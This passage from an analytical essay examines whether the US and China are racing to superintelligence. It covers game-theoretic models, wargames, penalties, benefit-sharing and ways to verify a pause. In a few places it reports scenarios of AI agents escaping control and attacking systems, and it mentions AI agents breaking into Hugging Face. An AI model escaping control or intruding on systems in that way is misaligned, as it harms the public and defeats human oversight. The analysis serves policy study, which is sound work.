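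The players weighed the value of winning against the danger of catastrophe, roughly as in the formal models. But Abraham et al. and Roussel et al. assume that two rival countries see the downsides in the same way, whereas in Two Moonshots the members of a single simulated cabinet disagreed about them. A real president would probably get conflicting advice too, and the decision might depend on which advisers he trusted.

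Other scenarios begin after something has gone wrong. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four RAND sessions in which players faced a cyberattack by AI agents that had escaped control. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten more, in which 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists dealt with a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus.

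The Intelligence Rising game, which ended in extinction in Paris, has produced more consistent results. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), the game's developers report that companies usually end up racing and often stress safety to governments while neglecting it internally. In the game, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use force to stop the leader from deploying. These results match the models' predictions, but the game's rules include several of the models' assumptions.

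Role-play is weak evidence about real decisions. The players lose nothing if the game ends in catastrophe, and they decide in a couple of hours what a government might debate for months. People who accept an invitation to a game about AGI may also take AGI more seriously than most officials do. In Two Moonshots, the players also receive intelligence reports that China has decided to race, whereas in the real world, whether it has is one of the main things in dispute.

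### What American leaders say and do

Politicians in both American parties have talked about an AI race for years. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican who told a hearing that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence". At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both wanted America to beat China.

Under President Biden, policy came fairly close to the models. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how some of his officials came to believe that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to get it would stay dominant. Sullivan also took the danger of losing control seriously, telling TIME that it was a "distinct possibility" and that winning would be pointless if the technology worked against its owners. A government with these beliefs could assign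 values to both V and D. From October 2022 the administration tried to slow China down by restricting its access to advanced chips, an option that many of the models leave out.

President Trump kept the language of a race but changed much of the policy. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" on its cover and begins by describing a race for global dominance. It promises to remove regulation and speed up data centre construction. The plan acknowledges that nobody understands the most advanced systems well, and it calls for research on how to control them. But, as TIME points out, it does not mention AGI or the danger of losing control of a superhuman system.

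Trump has since resisted even light restrictions. In May 2026, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, he postponed an order that would have set up a voluntary review of new models. Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he didn't want to get in the way. Twelve days later he signed a weaker version, which asks some companies to submit powerful models 30 days before release. In September, when the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slowdown, he insisted that the United States was "leading China, and all others" (quoted in Rendall et al.). The New York Times reported that he thought a smart president was all the country needed to rein in AI.

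The Trump administration's decisions on chips are hard to reconcile with a race to superintelligence. Only months after Trump took office, it resumed sales to China of Nvidia's H20, an AI chip. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) contrasts this decision with the slogan on the plan's cover. The administration later allowed sales of the more powerful H200. A government that expected the first superintelligence to decide the world's future would have little reason to sell its rival the means to build one. In early 2025, according to Rendall and colleagues, the administration also dismissed most federal employees who worked on AI.

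The sales make more sense if "winning" means gaining customers. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", and his colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. On this view, the United States gains whenever a Chinese company buys American chips. The contest has no end point, and the country in second place keeps its independence, so the fear of a decisive defeat, which drives deployment in most of the models, would be much weaker. Nvidia, which wants to sell more chips, has also argued that America wins by sharing its technology, so the administration may have adopted this definition partly because it suits an important industry.

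### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks that the supposed race between the two countries "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his argument at length. He argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that almost everyone who describes AI as a race is in the West. Many of them stand to gain from investment or looser regulation. He believes there is a real race to AGI, but mostly among American companies.

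Transformer's article, by one of his co-authors, gives examples. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that limits on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. OpenAI's suggestions to the Trump administration for the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in support of looser copyright rules. Interested parties can still be right, so although these examples show why people might exaggerate the race, they don't show that China isn't in it.

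The evidence from China is more important. China's most detailed AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, is mainly about using AI throughout the economy, and Transformer finds no reference in it to AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions general AI only to say that the country will explore its "development paths". China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The government has not tried to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would probably require. Several leading Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

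There is evidence on the other side. In 2017 China's government announced a goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself, writing with Stephen Cave, treated this kind of goal as a real change in strategy in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, an early warning about talk of a race (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018). The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba all say they are pursuing AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a one-trillion-yuan investment announced by the Bank of China, and a Reuters report that China's government has told leading AI specialists to avoid travelling to the United States. Ferguson has no doubt that the United States and China are racing, and in June 2026 he saw little sign of an agreement to control the race.

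None of this proves that the Chinese state is trying to build superintelligence first. A country can want to lead in AI, finance it heavily and guard its experts because it expects AI to transform the economy as electricity did. But a government with a secret programme would not describe it in a five-year plan, so published plans can't rule one out. The absence of a large concentration of chips is better evidence against such a programme, because the chips would be harder to hide.

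If China isn't racing now, it may be because it lacks the resources. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, explains that Chinese companies have too few advanced chips and too little capital to stake everything on AGI. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion in all, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. If shortages are holding China back, selling it more chips could change its behaviour. American officials would be wrong to say that China is already racing to superintelligence, but they might be right to fear that it would if it could. The evidence doesn't yet show whether China is waiting by choice.

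### How a mistaken belief can start a race

In the earlier trust game with D at 200, a government should wait if it sees at least a 49.5 percent chance that its rival will wait. Suppose both governments' views of the system's danger stay the same, but China's confidence that the United States will wait falls from 70 percent to 40 percent after a series of speeches about winning the race. China's best response is now to deploy. American intelligence notices the preparations and concludes that China was racing all along.

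Rendall and colleagues think China could come to feel compelled to race in this way. British experts give a similar warning in essays described in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. Describing AI as a race can also weaken those who argue for restraint. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race for dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

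This is a single anecdote, and there is no good evidence yet that American speeches have changed Chinese policy. Chinese officials might also give the speeches less weight because they can see that the United States sells advanced chips to Chinese companies. Correcting a false belief about the rival would not prevent a race in a prisoner's dilemma, such as the earlier example with D at 50.

The Manhattan Project is again a useful comparison. In 1942, its scientists had good reason to fear a German bomb, because chemists in Berlin had discovered fission and the Allies knew little about Germany's progress since then. The fear was mistaken, but the American bomb was nearly ready by the time anyone could show this. The Soviet Union, whose spies had followed the work, tested its own bomb in 1949.

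### Do leaders weigh the risk, or disbelieve it?

Many American officials seem to have rejected the risk rather than weighed it against the danger from China. Dean Ball worked on the Action Plan as a White House adviser before leaving in August 2025. He told TIME that most people in the administration thought an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, was "overblown and unlikely to happen". Some of Trump's allies in the technology industry regarded talk of existential risk as an excuse for censorship. Vice President Vance said in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. These statements date from 2025, before AI agents broke into Hugging Face and company leaders called for a slowdown, but Trump's remarks in September 2026 suggest he had not changed his mind.

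A leader might also deploy because he thinks the danger is imaginary. This differs from Tan's cancellation effect, in which governments know exactly how bad a catastrophe would be but deploy because holding back wouldn't prevent it. Better evidence of the danger could change the mind of a leader who doesn't believe in it, but it would do little to sway a government that already accepts the risk and is certain that its rival will go ahead.

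Even partial doubt about the estimate can turn a trust game into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a leader's advisers report a one percent risk, and he thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that they are right and otherwise no danger. He is then acting on a risk of 0.1 percent. If D is 200, a one percent risk would have put him in a trust game, and he would have waited if he trusted his rival enough. At 0.1 percent he expects to gain about 0.8 by deploying alone, so he prefers to deploy even if his rival is certain to wait.

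Governments may also be unable to produce a risk estimate that a leader would trust. Ferguson says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main office for testing advanced AI, has a budget of $10 million, less than a senior researcher earns at a top company. The participants in Two Moonshots wanted this kind of expertise and had to make their recommendations without it. If officials can't check a company's claim that its system is safe, they can only decide whether to believe it, and a leader who fears losing a race has a reason to believe it.

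Much less is known about what China's leaders think of the danger. In their published plans, they treat AI as a tool for economic and social goals, perhaps because they doubt that superintelligence is possible or because they don't want to discuss it in public. The two governments did agree in September 2026 to hold talks about AI.

Public pressure could make the risk matter to a politician who doesn't believe in it. In one poll that Ferguson cites, 76 percent of Americans thought AI needed regulation, and 60 percent of Trump's voters were worried about how fast it was developing. A president who considers a catastrophe impossible may still expect that ignoring the risk would lose him votes, even if the system turned out to be safe.

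## Could penalties or shared gains change the choice?

In Tan's model, the harm from ruin cancels out, so only a penalty or benefit that differs between first and second place can change the governments' behaviour. For example, a president who expects to lose votes by deploying an unsafe system faces a penalty that his rival doesn't share. Tan thinks voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. He proposes increasing the penalty for deploying first and reducing the loss from coming second.

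### A penalty for deploying first

Tan would penalise anyone who deploys a system without a safety certificate from an independent body. Before deploying, the developer would place a deposit in escrow with an outside custodian or put up the money through a catastrophe bond, which pays out when a defined event happens. The developer would get the deposit back after a safe deployment, but would lose it for deploying without a certificate, even if nothing went wrong.

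A fine due only after a catastrophe would be useless, because there might be nobody left to pay or collect it. Tan compares his trigger to the one used in bonds that cover major cyberattacks. Those bonds pay out based on measurable features of an incident, without waiting for the full damage to emerge.

Only the government that deploys pays the penalty, so it doesn't cancel out. Tan wants the penalty to be large enough that neither government deploys until the two countries together expect to gain. He calculates that it would have to be 2D, the two countries' combined loss from a catastrophe, and concedes that nobody could post that much. American agencies value a life at $10 million. At that value, the death of everyone in the United States would be a loss of nearly 120 years of national output, and 2D would be about 235 years.

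However, his formula doesn't match his description of the penalty. In the formula, a deployer pays the penalty only if the system escapes control, which at a one percent risk happens one time in a hundred. In his description, anyone who deploys without a certificate always loses the deposit. A penalty that is always charged can be a hundred times smaller and have the same effect. With an investment cost of 1, it would fall from 200 to 2 when D is 100, and from 2,000 to 20 when D is 1,000. On the valuation above, that is still more than two years of American output.

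A smaller deposit could also change some decisions. In the earlier example with a prize of 5, leading beat following by 3.95, so the certain loss of a deposit of 4 would be enough to make a government wait. The deposit would have to be about 44 if the government believed that its own system carried a 1 percent risk and its rival's 5 percent, with D at 1,000. It would have to be about 103 if the two systems were equally safe but the government thought it would lose 100 if a rival won. Tan accepts that a government might consider the deposit a fair price for total dominance.

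The penalty's effect also depends on how much risk the certifier accepts. If it would approve a system with a one percent risk, the penalty would never apply in the stylised case. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed in September 2026, provides for outside auditors, but *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* notes that it sets no penalties.

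### Giving the loser a share

The other proposal is to promise part of the prize to whoever comes second. The loser's share must be at least:

pD / (I + 2pD)

With a one percent risk and an investment cost of 1, this share is 33 percent when D is 100 and 48 percent when D is 1,000. At exactly that share, if a government deploys as soon as leading becomes better than following, both it and its rival expect to break even. The table shows how the loser's share affects the smallest prize for which a government would deploy to avoid coming second.

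| Loser's share of the prize | Smallest prize worth deploying for |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.01 |
| 10% | 1.26 |
| 25% | 2.02 |
| 33.3% | 3.03 |
| 40% | 5.05 |
| 47.6% | 21.2 |
| 50% | No prize is large enough |

Sharing the gains has most of its effect in the last few percentage points before an equal split, so a generous but unequal split does little. If both governments have already invested, giving the government that goes second any share below half leaves some reason to go first, however small the prize.

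A penalty would still work in that case, and the two measures reinforce each other. If D is 1,000 and the government has not yet paid the investment cost, giving the loser a quarter of the prize would reduce the penalty needed from 20 to 9.5, assuming the penalty is certain to be imposed. But sharing the prize does little to weaken the incentive to deploy first that comes from a government believing its own system is safer. That incentive was worth 40 in the earlier example, and nearly all of it would remain even if the prize were split equally.

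*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* shows how a smaller prize might slow companies down. In its main scenario, three companies race, and half of the industry's final value goes to the winner. Each company spends half its computing power on making AI more capable, and the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent. If only a quarter of the value depended on winning, each would spend about 8 percent of its computing power this way, and the risk would fall to 49 percent. These results don't carry over to a one percent risk, because the model can't reproduce its assumed race when the risk is below about 12 percent.

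### What could penalise a state?

No court can force the United States or China to pay a penalty the way a court can make a company give up a deposit. Other states would have to impose the penalty, which they could do through trade, the supply of chips or pressure from allies.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a trade penalty similar to Tan's. An International Artificial Intelligence Organization would certify states that met common standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. If the United States and China both joined, other countries would have a strong reason to follow. The threat would be much weaker against the United States or China, because few countries could afford to stop trading with either.

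Sanctions have a poor record against states that think their security is at stake. The United States imposed them on India and Pakistan after both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, but lifted most of them within a few years, and neither country gave up its weapons. Sanctions also take time to do damage, so they might not deter a government that expects a quick and decisive victory.

Withholding chips would take effect earlier, because a government needs them before it can deploy advanced AI, and a shortage may already be holding China back. But a penalty influences a choice only if the other side can avoid it by choosing differently. The United States restricted chip sales in 2022 and later relaxed the limits, but neither decision depended on whether China refrained from building superintelligence. China had no reason to think restraint would get it more chips.

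China can't threaten the United States with a chip shortage in the same way, but it can restrict exports of rare earth metals, which American manufacturers need. It did so in 2025, and within months the two governments had agreed a trade truce. This shows that economic pressure can influence a great power in a trade dispute, but it is weaker evidence that such pressure would work in a race that either side thinks will decide its survival.

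Pressure from allies has stopped some dangerous programmes. The United States persuaded South Korea in the 1970s and Taiwan in the 1980s, both of which depended on it for protection, to give up secret work on nuclear weapons. American allies have some power over the United States too, since Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced chips and a Dutch company makes the machines they need, but these allies would be putting pressure on the country that protects them.

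### From company pledges to deals between states

The idea of sharing the gains comes from a proposal for companies. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) suggests that AI companies promise to donate part of any extremely large future profits for the benefit of humanity. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent on those between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything higher. A company that made $5 trillion in profit in 2060 would owe about $488 billion, or roughly a tenth of it.

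The promise is cheap to make early, when each company's chance of earning such profits is small. At a one percent chance, signing would cost a company about $650 million in present value, roughly 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015.

The proposed scale falls short of what Tan's model requires, though it was not designed to stop a race. A company would have to earn about a fifth of world output before it owed a third of its profits, and it could never owe 48 percent. The money would also go to humanity in general, while Tan has in mind a treaty that would pay the loser.

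*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a pledge to the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, in which teams drop precautions to win. In the earlier example from that model, the leading team was 0.3 ahead of a rival, both thought defeat as bad as disaster, and the leader accepted a 70 percent risk. If both teams pledge half the prize to causes they value 80 percent as highly as keeping the money, winning matters less to them, and the risk falls to 46 percent. If they pledge three-quarters, the leader takes full precautions.

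Bova and colleagues find that companies often gain by signing the pledge if it takes effect only once everyone has joined, especially when the race is dangerous. In Tan's model, with a prize of 5 and D at 1,000, even a government certain to deploy first expects to lose about 6, so it too would be better off under a deal that led both sides to wait. Bova and colleagues also find that companies rarely want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead. That is a reason to expect companies to stay in the agreement during the race, but it doesn't show that the winner would pay afterwards.

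States could share resources, access to AI or profits, three approaches that Clare, Manning and Dennis distinguish in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*. The winner could cut off access or stop paying profits at any time. The loser would keep resources such as chips if they were handed over before anyone deployed. But such resources would also help the rival build its own system in the meantime, so a government afraid of losing would be reluctant to part with them.

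### Would the winner keep its promise?

A state with a decisive advantage would have no incentive to share, and nobody could force it to. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a deal therefore has to be made before anyone knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of having all of them. Even if both were sure to keep such a deal, a 20 percent share would do little to slow them down, because it would raise the smallest prize worth deploying for from 1.01 to only 1.68.

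Doubts about the promise quickly reduce its effect. Suppose a treaty promises the loser half the prize, but both governments see only an 80 percent chance that either side would keep the promise if it won. The loser's expected share is then 40 percent, and the governments will deploy for a prize of about 5. At a 50 percent chance, they will deploy for a prize of 2. With D at 1,000, they would have to be about 95 percent sure that the winner would share before the treaty had the effect Tan wants.

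Several writers doubt that states could be sure enough of penalties or shared gains to choose differently. Katzke and Futerman think no realistic commitment can change a state's payoffs enough when it believes its survival is at stake. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls binding promises to share benefits probably infeasible for technical reasons, but calls looser ones worth studying.

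*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a related promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. A government can often show good faith by making a sacrifice upfront, but here that proves little. A government that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would have even more to gain from being left alone until it won, so it would make the same sacrifice. Concern for its reputation might not restrain a government once it was dominant, and its leaders or their aims could change.

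Patell and Guest are more hopeful if the rival is unsure that a decisive advantage is possible, or expects to catch up later. The promise then only has to make the rival confident enough not to take drastic action, and may only have to last a few years.

#### Stakes in other hands

A promise is easier to believe if the winner would lose something by breaking it. With a prize of 5 and a 48 percent share for the loser, the winner would owe 2.4, so it would have to deposit something worth more than that with a third party. If the prize turned out to be 50, the winner would owe 24, and the original stake would be far too small. Patell and Guest make the same point about money in escrow, which might seem trivial to a country that AI had made much richer. They suggest increasing the stake as the economy grows, or using things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

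Returning the stake on a fixed date would also be a problem, because the United States could wait until then and break its promise the next day. Patell and Guest propose keeping a large number of American AI chips in a country that the United States doesn't control. American companies could use the chips remotely for as long as the promise held, so the chips would never have to return to the United States, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. A dominant United States might try to take them by force, but to succeed it would have to strike its rival and the host at the same time, before the host could destroy the chips.

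This is the most practical of the proposals for a stake, but it works only if the winner needs more chips than it has at home. The United States would have to keep sending new chips abroad as its computing power grew, and its rival would need to know that it had no large secret stocks of them. The host would also have to be willing to carry out the threat against a much stronger country.

#### Joint projects

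If two governments built and ran a single system together, neither would win alone, so neither would need to trust a winner to pay or have anything to gain by deploying first. If they shared the prize equally, they would have reason to deploy only if they expected the two countries to gain overall. With D at 1,000, the prize would have to be at least 21.2, compared with 1.01 in a race.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* lists several proposals for joint laboratories, including a Multinational AGI Consortium. Rendall and colleagues mention other proposals for an international monopoly on advanced AI, modelled on American plans for atomic energy after the Second World War. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. It failed largely because the United States wanted controls in place before it destroyed its bombs, while the Soviet Union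 wanted the bombs destroyed first.

A joint AI project would probably face the same dispute, because the leading country would have to share its lead before it could be sure the other would cooperate. Either partner could also copy the system and leave. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), restraint between two countries lasts only while each still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other.

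### Gains that can't be split

Bova and colleagues assume the prize can be divided like money, and Tan's formula relies on the same assumption. Two countries could split the profits from new medicines almost equally. But a military advantage depends on having more than the rival, so a winner that gave its rival half of its new weapons would lose it. Political standing is similar, because two countries can't both be the world's dominant power.

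Suppose a prize is worth 5, with 3 in money and 2 in military advantage, and investing costs 1. If the winner gave the loser half the money, leading would still be worth about 1 more than following, so both governments would deploy. The winner would have to give up about two-thirds of the money to remove the reason to go first. If the military advantage were worth over 1.01 more than the money, even giving the loser all the money wouldn't be enough. The governments would then have to make the advantage less valuable, for example by protecting their nuclear deterrents so that the winner couldn't use its lead to impose terms.

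Safety methods are easier to share because a government can give them away and still have them. Rendall and colleagues recall that during the Cold War the United States shared information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If Government A gave B the methods that kept its own risk at one percent, and B's risk fell from five percent to one percent, A would lose the reason to go first that was worth 40 in the earlier example. A wouldn't need to trust promises about the prize, though it would need to believe that B was using the methods. A might still refuse if the same methods would help B build a more powerful system.

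## Could an agreement to wait be verified and kept?

Sharing safety methods helps only if each government believes the other is using them. An agreement to wait has the same weakness, because neither side will hold back for long if its rival might be building or running a system in secret. The agreement is stable if each side can detect cheating and respond before the cheater gains from it.

### Breakout time

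The time a cheater needs to reach the forbidden capability is its breakout time. An agreement can hold if:

detection time + response time < breakout time

Suppose a forbidden system requires six months of computing on 100,000 advanced chips. If inspectors notice the work after two months, the other government has four months to confirm the evidence, choose a response and carry it out. The table shows how secret chips or better algorithms shorten that time.

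| Situation | Breakout time | Time left after two months' detection |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips, present algorithms | 6 months | 4 months |
| 50,000 extra hidden chips | 4 months | 2 months |
| Algorithms that halve the computing needed | 3 months | 1 month |
| Both | 2 months | None |

If a response takes three months, only the first row is safe, and it may not stay safe for long. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that pace, a six-month breakout time would shrink to five months in about nine weeks and to two months in just over a year. To keep it at six months, the two governments would have to halve the number of chips they allowed in one place every eight months, or slow research on algorithms.

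The response also has to take away the cheater's gain. If Government A only restarts its programme when it catches B, and both then work at the same speed, B keeps a lead of at least two months. That lead may be harmless if AI improves gradually, but it could be decisive if the first superintelligent system can stop all later ones. A could instead cut off B's supplies or, as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, sabotage the project.

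In the stylised case, both governments already have a system ready to deploy, so either might be able to break the agreement within hours. Each could encrypt its system and give half of the key to the other government, so that neither could run its own system alone. But a trained model is a computer file, and no inspector could prove that a government had not kept a secret copy. An agreement is therefore much easier to verify if the two sides reach it before either has trained the system they fear.

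### How good does detection have to be?

The earlier game with a one percent risk gives a rough answer. A government that cheats without being caught deploys alone. If its rival catches it in time, both deploy. Waiting is then the better choice if the chance of detection is at least:

1 − D/99

When D is 50, the two governments are in a prisoner's dilemma and would both break an unmonitored agreement, but a 49.5 percent chance of detection is enough to make them keep it. When D is 10, the chance must be 90 percent. Once D reaches 99, neither wants to cheat on a rival that is waiting, and monitoring only reassures each side that the other is waiting.

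False alarms could also destroy an agreement. Suppose B has a 5 percent chance of cheating each year, and monitoring catches 90 percent of cheating but also raises a false alarm in 5 percent of honest years. Slightly more than half of all alarms would then be false, and ten honest years would bring a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm. If A answered every alarm by racing or by attacking a data centre, the monitoring could start the conflict it was supposed to prevent. The two governments would therefore also need a quick way to investigate alarms together.

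### Finding the chips

Chips are the easiest part of an AI project to count, because a few companies make nearly all of the most advanced ones. Inspectors at their factories could record each new chip and track it to a registered data centre, much as American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of each other's missile plants under a 1987 treaty.

A chip can also help prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a coded question, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the whole exchange takes less than ten milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Its owner can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software of this kind.

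Neither method accounts for chips that are already missing. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That would be more than enough to shorten the breakout time in the example. China also makes its own chips, which a count based only on American sales would miss, so it would have to open its factories to inspection too.

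Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites. A hundred thousand chips of the type standard in 2024 need about 150 megawatts, as well as cooling equipment and power lines. Katzke and Futerman argue that such a project would be difficult to keep secret, and that counting data centres from space would reveal nothing new to an adversary. They concede that detection would become harder if developers could train a system across many scattered sites, or if better algorithms reduced the number of chips needed. If the same chips were split evenly among a hundred sites, each site would draw about 1.5 megawatts and might look like ordinary business premises from above.

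### Checking what the chips are doing

Satellite images can't show whether a data centre is being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. Inspectors would need access to the building or its records.

Yonadav Shavit described one method of verification in 2023 in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is working on, and the developer keeps a record of the whole training process. Inspectors choose some chips at random, take their snapshots and rerun short parts of the training to check the record. The sample can be small. If a developer secretly uses one percent of its chips for a forbidden model, checking 300 chips at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. But the method would miss chips at a secret site, because inspectors can only sample chips that are registered.

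Inspections can also expose too much. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because transparency conflicts with security. Inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also learn things that would help their own side in a war. The conflict is worst when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and a country uses it everywhere. Katzke and Futerman accept that this rules out a treaty on all AI. They expect a superintelligence project to be easier to recognise, and suggest keeping its computers apart from those that run military systems.

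That expectation was reasonable in 2024 but looks less secure now. The most advanced systems are also commercial products, which companies use to write code and do research. A government could hide a superintelligence project by presenting it as the next version of a product, and might sincerely believe that description.

Special hardware could reduce the need for human inspectors. A chip could record how much work it has done, limit how fast it exchanges data with other chips, or stop working unless both governments regularly renew its licence. Inspectors could also attach separate devices to the cables between chips and record the traffic. Checking it on a secure computer would reveal less to the other side. But the state that owns the equipment would have physical possession of it, and the money and skill to tamper with it. The buyer may also distrust the hardware. In July 2025 China's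 internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers had called for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors.

### People who would know

Engineers know things that sensors can't detect, such as whether a company has found a much cheaper way to train a model. An agreement could give inspectors the right to interview engineers privately, and offer rewards and asylum to anyone who exposed a violation.

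Whistleblowers have exposed secret programmes before, but slowly. The Soviet biological weapons organisation Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, yet Western governments learned its true scale only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, about fifteen years after its creation. Governments in an AI agreement might need to learn of a violation within two months. Whistleblowers may also become less useful as AI takes over more of the research, because fewer people would have to know about a violation.

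### How ready are these methods?

The most detailed recent assessment, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, identifies six largely independent approaches to verification. One uses security features inside chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on projects that use thousands of advanced chips, but warn that many of the tools have not yet been built or thoroughly tested.

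Several imperfect methods of detection can be effective in combination. If each of four methods had a 40 percent chance of exposing a violation within two months, and their failures were independent, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 87 percent. The failures might not be independent, though, because one good hiding place could defeat several methods at once. A small underground site with smuggled chips and a loyal staff would escape the factory count, the inspections and the special hardware.

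Katzke and Futerman think political will is a bigger obstacle than technology. That may be true of an agreement that allows for occasional mistakes and a slow response. But if violations must be detected within two months, the lack of tools to do this is also a serious obstacle. Even a government ready to negotiate now would have to wait for engineers to build them.

### Why openness may end in a sprint

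Tan warns that monitoring that calms a race early on could set off a sprint near the end. This could happen even if chip monitoring, independent audits and tools that reveal how a system works showed each government exactly how close the other was.

Suppose A has a system ready, the prize is 5 and D is 1,000, both in units of the investment cost. Inspectors correctly report that B needs another two years. A risks nothing by waiting, so it would deploy only for a prize above 11.1, and it continues its safety work. Two years later, the inspectors correctly report that B is nearly ready, and A now sees a 90 percent chance that B will deploy. A's threshold falls to about 2, below the prize of 5, so it deploys at once.

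The government that is behind might rush too, though it needs a stronger motive. If its unfinished system carries a 5 percent risk and its rival's finished one carries 1 percent, rushing raises its expected loss from ruin from 10 to 50. With the same prize, that makes sense only if it thinks its rival's safe victory would leave it worse off by more than about 37. It would let the safer system go first if it expected only to miss the prize, but might not if it expected to lose its independence.

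Tan would combine monitoring with a promise to share what the winner gains, so that the last stage matters less. Another solution is to set the limit so low that neither side comes within months of the goal. Neither government would then receive the report that starts the sprint, but both would give up much more of what AI could do for them.

### Four proposals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like today's methods, wants the lowest limits. Its report *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* distinguishes an "Off Switch" from a halt. The Off Switch is the set of laws, institutions and technical controls that would let governments stop dangerous AI work everywhere. Governments could build it before agreeing to use it, so a government not yet convinced of the danger would keep the option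 of halting later. The halt would last until researchers had good reason to believe that work could resume without a risk of catastrophe.

MIRI published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, a model from 2023. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The treaty would also ban research that could make the limits useless, because better algorithms shorten the breakout time. MIRI believes the treaty would have worked if governments had adopted it at once, but that further advances could weaken it. Companies already have models trained far above the limit, and people would still know how to build them despite inspections.

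The AI Futures Project published a more permissive plan, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. In its scenario, which is a recommendation and not a forecast, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the reasoning behind the plan is that people can't prevent superintelligence forever, but they can slow its arrival until the world is ready.

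The group would let each company continue under a risk ceiling, such as Gan's example of one percent a month. A company that stayed at that ceiling for ten years would run a 70 percent risk of catastrophe. Keeping its ten-year risk below one percent would require a ceiling of about one in 12,000 a month, and no existing test can measure a risk that small. A company might stay well below the ceiling most of the time, but someone would still have to estimate the risk, and governments that want to proceed have a reason to prefer low estimates.

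William MacAskill, the philosopher who co-wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, proposes a convention to negotiate rules instead of a finished treaty. Governments would agree in advance on a sign that AI was starting to speed up its own development. When experts judged that the sign had appeared, the United States would pause the most advanced work for about a month and invite other countries to the negotiations. A month's pause is easier to promise than a ten-year halt. However, the pause would come when the race was closest, and American leaders might refuse to stop unless China did too. If the talks failed, nothing in the plan would prevent both sides from starting again.

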